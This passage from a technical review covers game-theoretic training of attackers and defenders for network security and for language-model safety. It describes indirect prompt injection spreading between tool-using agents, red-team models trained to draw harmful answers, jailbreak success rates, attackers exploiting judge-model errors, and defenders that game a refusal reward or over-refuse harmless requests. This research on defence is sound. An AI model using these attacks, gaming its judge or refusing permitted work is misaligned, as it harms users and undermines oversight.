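The defender trained with the sparse reward kept the attacker mostly on users' computers, and Bates and colleagues consider its policy much better aligned with the aims of network security. But the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as it did against the standard defender, so an organisation that depends on that server might reasonably prefer the standard defender. Counting compromised hosts also involves a judgement about what matters, because it treats all hosts as equally important.

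One way to make that judgement explicit is to reward the outcome of the mission. In a project on military convoys described by Miles, Farmer and colleagues, the defender earns 5 for each vehicle that arrives on time with its cargo, 4 if the vehicle is late, 2 if it arrives without cargo and nothing if it doesn't arrive. This reward doesn't prescribe how the defender should act, but it comes only after many actions, and the defender has to learn which of them helped. In another project in the same programme, on ships, adding penalties for actions made learning faster.

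With multiple response oracles, designers don't have to settle on one training reward. They could run the same algorithm with a sparse reward, a dense one and a potential-based one, and treat each version as a separate oracle. If the payoff matrix records the outcome the organisation cares about, a defender trained with a misleading reward will get weight only when it also does well by that measure. The experiments by Bates and colleagues don't test this, because their attackers follow fixed rules and never respond to the defender.

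### Evidence for an assurer

Assurance means deciding whether such a defender is safe enough to deploy. Palmer and colleagues describe it as an open challenge and propose their analysis as a contribution. The payoff matrix shows an assurer how every defender performed against every attacker found so far, instead of a single average against one scripted opponent. The equilibrium mixture also has a known worst result against the attackers in the pool, apart from sampling error. If a new attack becomes known, the assurer can add it as a column and check whether that result still holds.

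The matrix gives no such limit for attackers outside the pool, and the simulator restricts which attackers can enter it. In one of the projects that Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe, the learned attacker could only discover devices, inspect a device and run an exploit. More training could not teach it to steal a password by deceiving an employee.

Even small modelling choices, such as the order of moves, can greatly affect the results. When the order was random, the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row. In the 50-machine tests, even the best of the five training rewards then led to about 20 times as many compromised machines as when the attacker always moved first. This matters because real attackers don't take turns.

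By August 2024, the largest network that the programme's trained defenders had successfully protected had about twenty nodes, while real networks can have hundreds or thousands. Most of the projects had used no more than five network layouts or attackers, which Miles, Farmer and colleagues report led to overfitting. One project tried to correct the overfitting by having GPT-4 design 80 artificial networks, 60 for training and 20 for testing. Defenders trained on more of the 60 networks did better on the test networks.

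Independent tests can add evidence that the loop cannot produce. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that BAE Systems was working with teams from CASTLE, a related American programme, to test its agents against unfamiliar attackers and network layouts. The programme also planned its first exercise with human attackers, using a different defender from the company Trustworthy AI. Human attackers can try methods that the simulator's designers did not think to include.

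## Estimating the payoff matrix with few simulations

With three learners per side, ten rounds of double oracle produce a payoff matrix of 900 pairings, and the simulator has to play each one repeatedly because chance affects every episode. The error of the average payoff shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

The number of pairings is the product of the pool sizes, so each new policy needs more simulations than the last, while the training budget per response usually stays the same. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1,000 simulations per pairing and about 10,000 per response. In a two-player game, adding each side's tenth policy would then take 19,000 simulations for the matrix and 20,000 for training. Adding each side's hundredth would take 199,000 for the matrix and the same 20,000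 for training. With four players, adding each player's tenth policy would take about 3.4 million simulations for the matrix. But if four simulations per pairing are enough, adding each side's hundredth policy in the two-player game would take only 796 for the matrix, far fewer than for training.

Lanier and Vorobeychik designed MetaDOAR to speed up the search for responses. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate the payoff matrix. Its method, regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), simulates some entries and predicts the others. Whether this is safe depends on how errors in the payoffs affect the equilibrium.

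### Errors count only where the opponent plays

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves the bound mentioned earlier, that at an equilibrium of the estimated game neither player's regret within the pool exceeds twice the largest payoff error. It also works out how many simulations are needed to estimate the payoffs to a given accuracy. If each side has 21 policies and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, standard concentration inequalities require about 2,100 simulations of each pairing, more than 900,000 in total, to be 95 per cent sure that every estimated payoff is within 0.05 of its true value. Regret within the pool could still be as high as 0.1 at that accuracy.

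The bound depends on the least accurate entry in the matrix, so it is nearly useless for a method that deliberately leaves some entries inaccurate. Lanier and colleagues prove a sharper bound. Let $D$ be the matrix of the defender's true payoffs and $\hat D$ the matrix of estimates, with a row for each defender policy and a column for each attacker policy. Let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the defender's and attacker's equilibrium mixtures in the estimated game.

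Take any alternative defender policy. According to the estimates, it does no better against $\hat q$ than the defender's mixture does. If it really does better, the estimates must have made the alternative look too bad, the mixture look too good, or both. The defender's true gain from switching is therefore at most the sum of these two errors. The alternative's payoff is an average over the attacker's policies, weighted by $\hat q$, so its error is the same weighted average of the errors in its row. The error in the mixture's payoff is an average of such row errors, weighted by $\hat p$. An attacker policy with probability zero adds nothing to either. In symbols, the defender's regret satisfies

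$$\rho_D\le\max_i\sum_j\hat q_j\,(D_{ij}-\hat D_{ij})+\sum_{i,j}\hat p_i\,\hat q_j\,(\hat D_{ij}-D_{ij}).$$

Replacing every error with the largest one gives the older bound. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium, the bound must also include that equilibrium's regret in the estimated game. The same argument works for the attacker with the roles reversed, and it doesn't require a zero-sum game.

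Suppose the attacker's mixture and the errors in the defender's payoffs are as follows.

| Attacker policy | Probability | Largest error in its column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 |

The older bound on the defender's regret is 2 × 0.60 = 1.2, which exceeds the whole payoff range. Weighting the errors by the attacker's probabilities gives 2 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.056.

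This covers only the defender's regret. The attacker might gain by switching to policy 3, so the attacker's payoffs for that policy still matter against every policy the defender's mixture plays with positive probability.

### Counting the entries that matter

To rule out a better policy for the defender, we need the payoff of every defender policy against every attacker policy in the attacker's mixture. If the defender's pool has $n_D$ policies and the attacker's mixture uses $s_A$, that makes $n_Ds_A$ entries. Checking the attacker's alternatives takes another $n_As_D$. The pairings of two policies that are both in use appear in both counts, so the total is

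$$B^*=n_Ds_A+n_As_D-s_Ds_A.$$

An entry can be left out only if neither of its policies is in the equilibrium mixtures, so the number that can be left out depends on how many policies those mixtures contain. With 21 policies per side and two in each mixture, 19 × 19 = 361 of the 441 entries can be left out and 80 matter. With twelve in each mixture, only 9 × 9 = 81 can be left out and 360 matter.

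The mixtures aren't known until the game is solved, so Lanier and colleagues alternate between solving and simulating. The program solves the game with some payoffs predicted, simulates all the entries that matter for the resulting mixtures, and solves it again. It stops when the latest mixtures need no further simulation. In every round before the last, the mixtures include a policy whose row or column is incomplete, and the program completes it, so there can be at most $n_D+n_A$ rounds. In the worst case, the program simulates the whole matrix.

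The saving can be larger late in a run. If both pools grow from 20 to 21 policies, the matrix gains 41 entries. If each player's old mixture uses two policies and neither new policy enters the mixtures, only four of those entries matter, the ones that pair each new policy with the two policies in the opponent's old mixture.

Predictions for the remaining entries can be very wrong without increasing either player's regret. But they can affect which equilibrium the solver finds. In a general-sum game, one equilibrium may be much better for the defender than another, and the bound doesn't cover that difference.

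Simulating fewer entries can even improve the result. Lanier and colleagues tested this in a game where every defender policy has a hidden quality $x_i$ and every attacker policy a hidden quality $y_j$. Before rescaling, the payoffs are $x_i(y_j+0.3)$ for the defender and $y_j(0.3-x_i)$ for the attacker. Simulating only the 80 entries that mattered and predicting the rest gave an average exploitability of 0.017, compared with 0.033 from simulating all 441. Each payoff is the product of one number for the row and one for the column, so a simple model can use results from the whole matrix to reduce the noise in each prediction. Few real security games are likely to have this structure.

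### Regret-weighted payoff sampling

RWPS has a fixed simulation budget, which may be too small to cover all the entries that matter. It chooses entries as follows.

1. Give every policy an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. One option is to feed the policy 32 fixed test states and record the average and spread of its actions, which requires no simulated games.
2. Train three small neural networks to predict both players' payoffs from a pair of embeddings. Each network learns from a different random sample of the entries simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds of PSRO. The average of their predictions fills the unsimulated entries, and their disagreement $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ measures the uncertainty.
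3. Solve the game 32 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the policies and randomly varied predictions. Average the resulting mixtures, then blend each average with equal weights. With the default settings, equal weights make up a quarter of the blend.
4. Score every unsimulated entry by $\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij}$, where $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$ are the blended mixtures.
5. Simulate the entry with the highest score. In 15 per cent of selections, pick an entry at random instead.
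6. Retrain the networks after each third of the budget. At the end, give the solver the complete matrix, with measured values wherever they exist.

Step 3 solves the matrix game repeatedly because a single solution may give zero weight to a policy that belongs in the true equilibrium. Solving a small matrix game takes milliseconds, so the repetition adds little computation time. Averaging the mixtures before multiplying them gives weight to pairings of policies from different solutions. If one solution pairs defender 1 with attacker 1 and another pairs defender 2 with attacker 2, this order gives weight to the two cross-pairings, while averaging the products would give them none.

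The score does not quite match the theory. Suppose each pool has ten policies, and the averaged mixtures give defender 1 and attacker 1 a probability of 0.6 each and defender 2 and attacker 2 a probability of zero. Blending changes each 0.6 to 0.475 and each zero to 0.025.

| Pairing | Blended weights | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1, attacker 1 | 0.475 × 0.475 | 0.02 | 0.0045 |
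| Defender 2, attacker 1 | 0.025 × 0.475 | 0.20 | 0.0024 |
| Defender 2, attacker 2 | 0.025 × 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

RWPS would simulate the first pairing. But if the final mixtures also use probabilities of 0.6, an error of 0.20 in the second pairing could hide a gain of 0.12 from switching to defender 2, while an error of 0.02 in the first could hide a gain of at most 0.012. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't cover possible deviations like this one well enough, and they leave developing a score that directly targets such deviations to future work.

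The random checks protect against a different, rare failure. Two attackers may act identically in all 32 test states but very differently elsewhere. If the program has simulated one of them often and found it weak, it will predict that the other is weak too, even though the other may be the best attack in the pool. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule that uses only embeddings and past results can fail in this way. In ordinary tests, the random checks made little difference, and turning them off sometimes gave the best result.

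### Results at 256 episodes

The main experiments used the game with hidden qualities and a version of Colonel Blotto in which each player distributes five soldiers over three fields that have different values for the two players. There are 21 ways to distribute the soldiers. In each game, the pools grew from 3 to 14 policies per side over twelve rounds. Each simulated entry of the payoff matrix took four episodes, with random noise equal to a tenth of the payoff range.

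Exploitability here means the larger of the two players' regrets against all 21 strategies, as a fraction of the payoff range. The table shows averages over 16 runs.

| Method | Episodes | Hidden qualities | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random entries, same value for all others | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
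| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Full matrix | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search, from 2008, looks for a pair of policies in which neither player would gain by switching alone. It starts from the most promising pair found so far and simulates each player's alternatives.

RWPS clearly did better than the other methods with the same budget. The full matrix was significantly better than RWPS in Colonel Blotto, where little saving was expected because 360 entries were relevant. With hidden qualities, RWPS had a lower average than the full matrix, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper describes the budget as 5 per cent of the matrix per round, but this adds up to 64 entry evaluations over the whole run, about a third of the final 196 entries.

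RWPS's lead over minimum-regret-first search may also be less stable than it appears in the table. In a separate set of five runs of the hidden-quality game, RWPS averaged 0.045 and minimum-regret-first search averaged 0.053. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with random numbers, RWPS's average rose to 0.060, slightly worse than that of minimum-regret-first search. Minimum-regret-first search also did better at low budgets when the pools were fixed and there were no earlier results to learn from.

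Prediction accounted for 62 per cent of the total improvement in both games, and the score accounted for the rest. Choosing entries at random but predicting the others with the networks reduced exploitability from 0.113 to 0.058 in the game with hidden qualities, and from 0.293 to 0.162 in Colonel Blotto.

The episode counts exclude the search for responses, which came from a list of 21 known strategies. If a reinforcement learner needed 10,000 episodes to train each response, saving 528 episodes would matter little. The results are therefore most relevant to simulators where estimating a payoff reliably takes many more than four episodes.

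### A different kind of guarantee

The low scores for progressive sampling are weak evidence of its quality, because the budget was far too small for it. *Learning Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) explains that accurate estimates of all the payoffs are enough to recover all the equilibria, while finding a single equilibrium can take fewer simulations. In *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2020), Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald aim for guarantees that hold across the game. Their method samples in stages and stops simulating a strategy's payoffs once it has estimated them well enough to compute equilibria.

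The published version starts with 294 simulations per entry. In the last round of the RWPS experiments, the total budget was ten entry evaluations. When Lanier and colleagues increased the budget to a hundred times what the full matrix requires, progressive sampling with pruning reached 0.005 with hidden qualities and 0.013 in Colonel Blotto. RWPS did about equally well, reaching 0.007 and 0.015.

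For RWPS, the weighted bound was much tighter than the older one, typically 2.3 times the true exploitability across 240 test runs, compared with 11.4 times. Although Lanier and colleagues conclude that their bounds need no access to the true payoffs, a user who lacks those payoffs cannot calculate the tight bounds. These bounds contain the differences between the estimates and the true payoffs.

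The paper also provides a computable certificate, which is an upper bound on exploitability. The calculation assigns every unsimulated payoff its highest possible value, so that no profitable deviation is missed, and finds the best deviation. It then subtracts the measured payoff of the player's mixture and adds a margin for sampling error. The bound held in all 48 test runs but was very loose. With hidden qualities, it averaged about 0.94, while true exploitability averaged 0.017 with useful embeddings and 0.038 with random ones. In Colonel Blotto, the bound averaged 0.52 and true exploitability 0.062.

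Sampling error accounts for much of the gap. If only 80 entries matter and all have been simulated, tighter certificates require the following numbers of simulations.

| Certified exploitability | Episodes per entry | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

Simulating all 441 entries four times takes 1,764 episodes. A certificate of 0.05 takes about 18 times as many, even though it uses less than a fifth of the entries. Finding a good mixture can therefore take far fewer simulations than proving that it is good.

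### CyGym and a network of language-model agents

Lanier and colleagues also tested RWPS on *CyGym*, the network game in which players act on sets of machines. They took six policies per side and gave every method the payoffs for all pairings of five policies from each side. This left 11 entries to simulate, as if each side had just added a policy. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one entry, while random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the 11. Choosing entries at random worked almost as well as choosing them by score, provided RWPS still predicted the entries that were not simulated.

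The second test used a new game, the Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG). Each machine in the network hosts an agent based on a language model, which works by calling software tools. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection that doesn't require breaking into the machine. The agent then pursues the attacker's goal alongside its own task. This attack is hard to notice because the legitimate work may still finish normally. The attacker can instead redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but is easier to detect. A compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to other agents through its output.

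The defender can audit an agent, give it a corrective prompt, reset it or cut its connections. Audits are unreliable, but they are more likely to catch attacks of higher value. A reset restores normal behaviour but erases the agent's working context. The attacker cannot see resets, so it must probe the network to learn which agents it still controls. The players value outcomes independently, so the game is general-sum. The game describes each agent mainly by whether it is benign or malicious and how old its context is, so the experiment tests payoff estimation in a model of such networks. It doesn't measure how easily any particular language model can be manipulated.

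In ANSG, each side had seven policies and 36 of the 49 payoffs were already known, which left 13 entries. RWPS again reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of them. It needed four when it chose entries at random instead of by score, so the score helped more in ANSG than in *CyGym*.

These tests used a simplified version of the prediction method. Each policy's embedding was only an identity label, so the model could learn that a policy generally does well or badly, but not that two policies behave alike. In ANSG, the neural networks predicted the missing payoffs less accurately than a plain average, so the researchers used a simple row-and-column model instead. This model can estimate a new policy's whole row from one simulated payoff, which may explain why the first simulation helped so much.

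In a third simulator, Cyberwheel, RWPS had no advantage. Random variation between episodes was larger than the differences between policies, and every method that simulated any entries reached near-zero exploitability.

All of these figures measure exploitability within known strategy sets. In the artificial games, the researchers could check all 21 strategies because no others existed, but in *CyGym* and ANSG they checked only the six or seven policies already in each pool. A newly trained attacker might still exploit a defence with zero measured exploitability, and neither the weighted bound nor the certificate would reveal it.

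### Dropping the payoff simulations

Training already produces results for many pairings, because the learner plays against policies drawn from the opponent's pool. Liu and colleagues use these results instead of simulating the matrix separately. They call any PSRO variant that does this simulation-free, although the learner still needs the simulator. Anytime PSRO, which shifts weight towards the pool policies that do best against the current response, already fits the description. It gives policy $j$ the weight

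$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{\eta S_j}}{\sum_k e^{\eta S_k}},$$

where $S_j$ is the policy's average result over its last 1,000 episodes and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights change.

As the pool grows, each policy gets fewer of these episodes and its average becomes less reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the pool to a window of 30 policies. When a new policy arrives, the program chooses an old one to remove using a "sketchy" payoff matrix of results from training. These results are partly out of date because the learner kept improving while it produced them, but identifying a weak policy doesn't require exact payoffs.

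To choose which policy to remove, the program finds an equilibrium of the rough matrix, sets aside the policies with positive weight in it, and repeats this with the rest until none are left. It then removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. Removing the policy with the lowest average payoff could discard the only one that beats a dangerous opponent.

The window method had lower exploitability than the other methods in two-player Goofspiel and slightly lower exploitability than the best alternative in Leduc poker. Ordinary PSRO took 2.6 times as long as the window method in Leduc poker, 1.8 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.2 times as long with three players. One would expect a larger saving with three players, because the full matrix then has an entry for every combination of three policies.

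However, the final mixture is normally computed from an accurate payoff matrix. To compare the methods fairly, Liu and colleagues evaluated all of them with the equilibrium mixtures of their strategy sets, which the window method cannot compute accurately by itself. A user of the window method would have to compute the mixture from the rough matrix or simulate the pairings of the final policies. With 30 policies per side, there are up to 900 pairings, though this has to be done only once.

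Removing policies is also risky in security games, because an attacker can return to an old method after the defender has stopped training against it. Liu and colleagues give a convergence proof for an idealised version that removes only policies with zero equilibrium weight. The proof relies on the sum of the players' utilities never falling. In a zero-sum game this sum is always zero, so the proof does not rule out a loop in which the algorithm keeps removing and relearning the same policies.

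*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) also avoids building the payoff matrix. It draws opponents from the current meta-strategy, plays each pool policy against them and averages the results. This directly estimates the weighted row averages that appear in the regret bound by Lanier and colleagues. But the estimates apply only to the current meta-strategy, while a stored matrix can be reused when the meta-strategy changes.

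### Sharing experience between responses

Joint-experience best response instead reduces the number of episodes needed for training. In ordinary PSRO, the attacker and the defender learn from separate sets of episodes. Bighashdel and colleagues (2026) record one set in which both sides play their current mixtures, and train both responses on it.

The recording shows only what the current mixtures do. If the guard's mixture never includes warehouse B, the data don't show what would happen if the guard went there. This basic version worked well in Kuhn poker, where the recorded games covered every situation, but it stopped improving early in Leduc poker. Making the learner copy the old mixture wherever data were scarce helped only a little, because the learner then couldn't discover anything new there.

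Targeted exploration worked better. At each decision during data collection, a player follows its current mixture with probability $1-\delta$ and the response it is learning with probability $\delta$. The data then include more of the situations that the new response would encounter. They also give each learner information about how its opponent is about to change. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest that this advance information is why this version improved faster than standard PSRO in early rounds.

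Exploration also makes each side learn to respond to a slightly different opponent. For two-player zero-sum games, Bighashdel and colleagues derive a guarantee of an $(\varepsilon+2R\delta)$-equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned responses fall short of optimal and $R$ is the payoff range. But targeted exploration worked best at $\delta=0.5$, where the bound on regret is at least $R$. Regret can never exceed $R$, so the guarantee is uninformative at that setting.

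Another weakness of the proof is that it treats exploration as a change of at most $\delta$ in the mixture of complete policies, although players explore separately at every decision. With $\delta=0.1$ and five decisions, an opponent explores at least once in 41 per cent of episodes. The support for the good results therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

In Leduc poker, targeted exploration used one million response episodes, compared with standard PSRO's two million, and came close to its accuracy. Training the responses separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and would bring the total to about 1.1 million. Targeted exploration also roughly matched PSRO in the three games with continuous movement.

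With one attacker and one defender, sharing the data can save at most half of the training episodes. It doesn't reduce the number of simulations needed to update the payoff matrix after every round. RWPS could reduce that number, since it needs only the finished policies, however they were trained.

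## Language models as players and as writers of strategies

Sharing experience between the two sides reduces the number of training episodes, but a reinforcement learner still needs thousands for each response. A large language model can instead write a response as a program, given a description of the game and the opponents. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this change and leaves the rest of the PSRO loop as it was. Language models can also be the players, with one model learning to attack and another learning to resist. A third model usually decides who won, so the payoff matrix also contains that model's mistakes.

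### Writing a best response as code

Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO) computes an equilibrium of the pool as usual. It then writes a prompt with the rules of the game, the format the code must follow, and either the source code of the main opponents or a summary of how they play. A language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, returns a program that chooses an action from each observation. The program plays against the equilibrium mixture to get a score, and one of three procedures decides what enters the pool:

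- Zero-shot generation accepts the first program.
- Linear refinement asks for a new version if the program loses on average. It makes up to ten attempts and keeps a new version only if it scores higher.
- AlphaEvolve, the system that also designed new meta-strategy solvers, revises many programs in parallel.

Linear refinement stops as soon as a program breaks even against the equilibrium mixture. The test games are symmetric and zero-sum, so the mixture also breaks even against itself, and the new program may be no improvement on it.

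The two test games are repeated rock-paper-scissors and Leduc poker, neither of which is a security game. The first lasts 1,000 rounds, and a player can win by spotting patterns in the opponent's moves. The opponents were 43 hand-written programs from international competitions. The second lasts 100 hands, and the opponents were a near-equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls and a player who folds whenever possible. The table shows the average return against these opponents and the loss to whichever of them did best.

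| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average return | Worst loss | Leduc poker: average return | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| CSRO, linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| CSRO, zero-shot | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | – | – |
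| Near-equilibrium poker strategy | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

CSRO clearly beat the version of PSRO that uses reinforcement learning, but that was a weak baseline in rock-paper-scissors. A player who moves at random breaks even on average against anyone, while the PSRO mixture lost 109 points. Contextual regret minimisation, an existing method that learns by self-play, had better averages than every version of CSRO in the table. The poker results are more convincing. The AlphaEvolve version of CSRO lost little to the near-equilibrium strategy and won 110.3 against the player who always calls, while the near-equilibrium strategy won 62.1 against that player.

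Hennes and colleagues call the worst loss "within population exploitability". Real exploitability could be much higher, because none of the test opponents had trained against the finished programs.

The description of the opponents was essential. Without it, zero-shot generation still had an average return of 135.3 in rock-paper-scissors, but its worst loss rose to 614.2. Gemini's training data probably included strategies for this well-known game, which would explain the good average. Describing the five opponents with the most weight generally worked better than describing only those above a minimum probability. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, and a response to that program alone could be brittle. DeDOL mixed in the rest of the pool for the same reason.

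Readable strategies would let a defender see which weakness an attacker's program exploits, check whether a defence relies on the attacker keeping to a fixed schedule, and correct a faulty rule without retraining. The best poker program, for example, calculates the value of a raise from its estimate of how often the opponent folds. But a readable program can still be hard to predict. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors and weights each by the fifth power of its score. Its comments explain what the code should do, which may differ from what it does, so a defender would still need to test such a program. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games with very large observations, which would include many network games.

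### Writing the environments too

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra et al., 2026) uses a language model on both sides. One side writes environments, such as mazes with locked doors or streets with erratic traffic, and the other writes programs to get through them. The environment writer has much the same role as nature in the MIRROR patrol games, although COvolve's games are not security games either.

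Each entry in the payoff matrix is a program's success rate over 100 episodes in one environment. The environment writer proposes several changes to the latest environment and keeps the version in which the current equilibrium mixture of programs does worst. The policy writer looks only for the program that does best in the latest environment, whereas in standard PSRO each side responds to the other's mixture.

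The equilibrium mixture maximises the lowest success rate across all environments so far. Sygkounas and colleagues compared it with using only the latest program and with weighting all programs equally. In the run they present in detail, the latest program did worse on earlier environments, while the mixture maintained its performance. The success rates on environments that neither side had written were as follows.

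| Unseen environment | Latest program | Equal weights | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Maze with a key and a door | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in a new town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

Equal weights did badly because they gave weak early programs as much weight as later ones. The evidence that the equilibrium beats the latest program is weaker, because the two tied in all three mazes and the driving results come from only two runs of the loop.

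An adversary that minimises the programs' success could write impossible tasks, so the environment writer must use helper functions that ensure each task is feasible. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest minimax regret as a more principled alternative for future work. The adversary would then gain nothing from an impossible maze, because every program has zero regret there.

### A red-teaming game with two pools

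Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned the red-teaming of language models into a PSRO game in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. The players are real models with three billion parameters that hold conversations, whereas the agentic network security game represented each language-model agent with a few variables. The red team tries to get harmful answers, and the blue team tries to avoid giving them.

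A conversation has three rounds. The first prompt comes from a dataset written by people, and the red team writes the next two in response to the blue team's answers. After each round, a toxicity model trained on human safety judgements scores the exchange, giving positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to safe ones. The red team's utility is the sum of the scores, and the blue team's is the negative of that sum. The oracle trains each approximate best response with proximal policy optimisation, using about 20,000 conversations.

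Red-team models often repeat themselves. In an earlier study cited by Ma and colleagues, two topics accounted for 78 per cent of the attacks from a model trained against a fixed defender. They therefore add a diversity bonus to the red team's response objective:

$$\pi'\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \bigl[u_R(\pi,\sigma_B)+\tau f(X_R\cup\{\pi\})\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma_B$ is the blue team's mixture, $X_R$ is the red team's pool, and $f$ adds up the distances between numerical summaries of what the models in the pool write. The convergence proof requires the weight $\tau$ to shrink to zero, because otherwise the oracle would keep maximising something other than the utility in the matrix.

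Over 15 iterations, estimated exploitability, the sum of both sides' regrets, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The success rate of the human-written opening prompts fell from 52 to 1 per cent. Matches between models from different training methods show why a single opponent isn't enough:

| Red team | Blue team | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| trained against a fixed blue team | that fixed blue team | +10.02 |
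| trained against a fixed blue team | from the PSRO loop | −6.90 |
| fixed | trained against that fixed red team | −9.65 |
| from the PSRO loop | trained against a fixed red team | +7.43 |

Each specialist beat the opponent it had trained against and lost to a model from the loop, much like the overfitted laser-tag players.

The researchers also tested their red teams on other open models. In the third round, a model from the twelfth iteration got harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat 56 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a red team trained against a fixed opponent. Against the largest Llama 2 model, the rates were 13 and 3 per cent. However, the toxicity model used in training also scored these tests, so the results can't show whether the attackers had learned to exploit its errors.

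### What a judged payoff means

In the night-guard game, an attack either succeeds or fails. In a conversation, a judge model has to decide whether an answer was harmful. The matrix therefore contains

$$\hat u(i,j)=u(i,j)+b(i,j),$$

where $u$ is the utility the designers care about and $b$ is the judge's average error for that pair of policies.

Suppose attacker A gets harmful answers in 30 per cent of conversations, and the judge counts them correctly. Attacker B gets them in only 5 per cent, but its wording leads the judge to flag 60 per cent. The oracle will select B because it scores higher, and the next defender will learn to avoid whatever the judge flags. Simulating more conversations doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of the flag rate more precise without correcting the judge's errors.

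The earlier bounds on regret within the pool cover the judge's errors like any other payoff errors. But an oracle searches for policies with high judged payoffs, and some of those payoffs are high because the judge overestimates them. A judge that was accurate for the old pool may therefore be much less accurate for the next response. Measuring exploitability with the same judge would not reveal this loss of accuracy.

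In one example from Ma and colleagues, three models answered a request for a news headline about a politician. The toxicity model gave the answers scores from 7 to 15, all on the harmful side, while another automatic detector flagged none of them. The researchers also trained one toxicity model on 30,000 examples and another on 300,000. The model trained on the smaller dataset overfitted, and the game that used it as the judge was less stable and produced more repetitive text.

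The blue team had learned that refusing with a stock phrase earned a high reward, so the researchers also tested a filter that used a list of phrases to catch refusals. The filter failed because the blue team found many other ways to refuse.

### Training attacker and defender together

Most later work drops the pools and trains the latest attacker and defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides. The attacker rewrites equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a defender that refuses everything loses reward on the harmless ones. A separate model, WildGuard, classifies the prompt and the answer as harmful or harmless and detects whether the answer is a refusal.

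Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for a simplified zero-sum version. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores below 0. A defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could gain by using it, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium. But the judge determines what counts as safe, and the proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

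On the WildJailbreak set of adversarial prompts, attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time before training. Training the defender on fixed attacks lowered this to 50.5 per cent, and self-play lowered it to 37.2 per cent. When only the attacker was trained, 86 per cent of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas with self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent, even without a diversity bonus.

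*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models in a general-sum game. Paulus and colleagues argue that in a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to decline. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A separate check ensures that the attacker's rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning.

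Paulus and colleagues compared both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The attacks in the first two rows use fixed prompts, and those in the last two use methods that adapt to the defender.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
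| PAIR, readable attacks | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| GCG, often unreadable attacks | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame did much better in the first three tests but not against GCG, which uses a type of attack that AdvGame wasn't trained on. Its defence also made some models refuse too many harmless requests. A Llama model trained with AdvGame answered 69.9 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8 per cent.

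AdvGame generates its training conversations with a moving average of each model's parameters, which smooths out sudden changes, and does not keep a pool of policies. Without the averages, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7 to 19.9 per cent. With a fixed attacker, it rose only to 5.1 per cent on HarmBench, but from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent on WildJailbreak.

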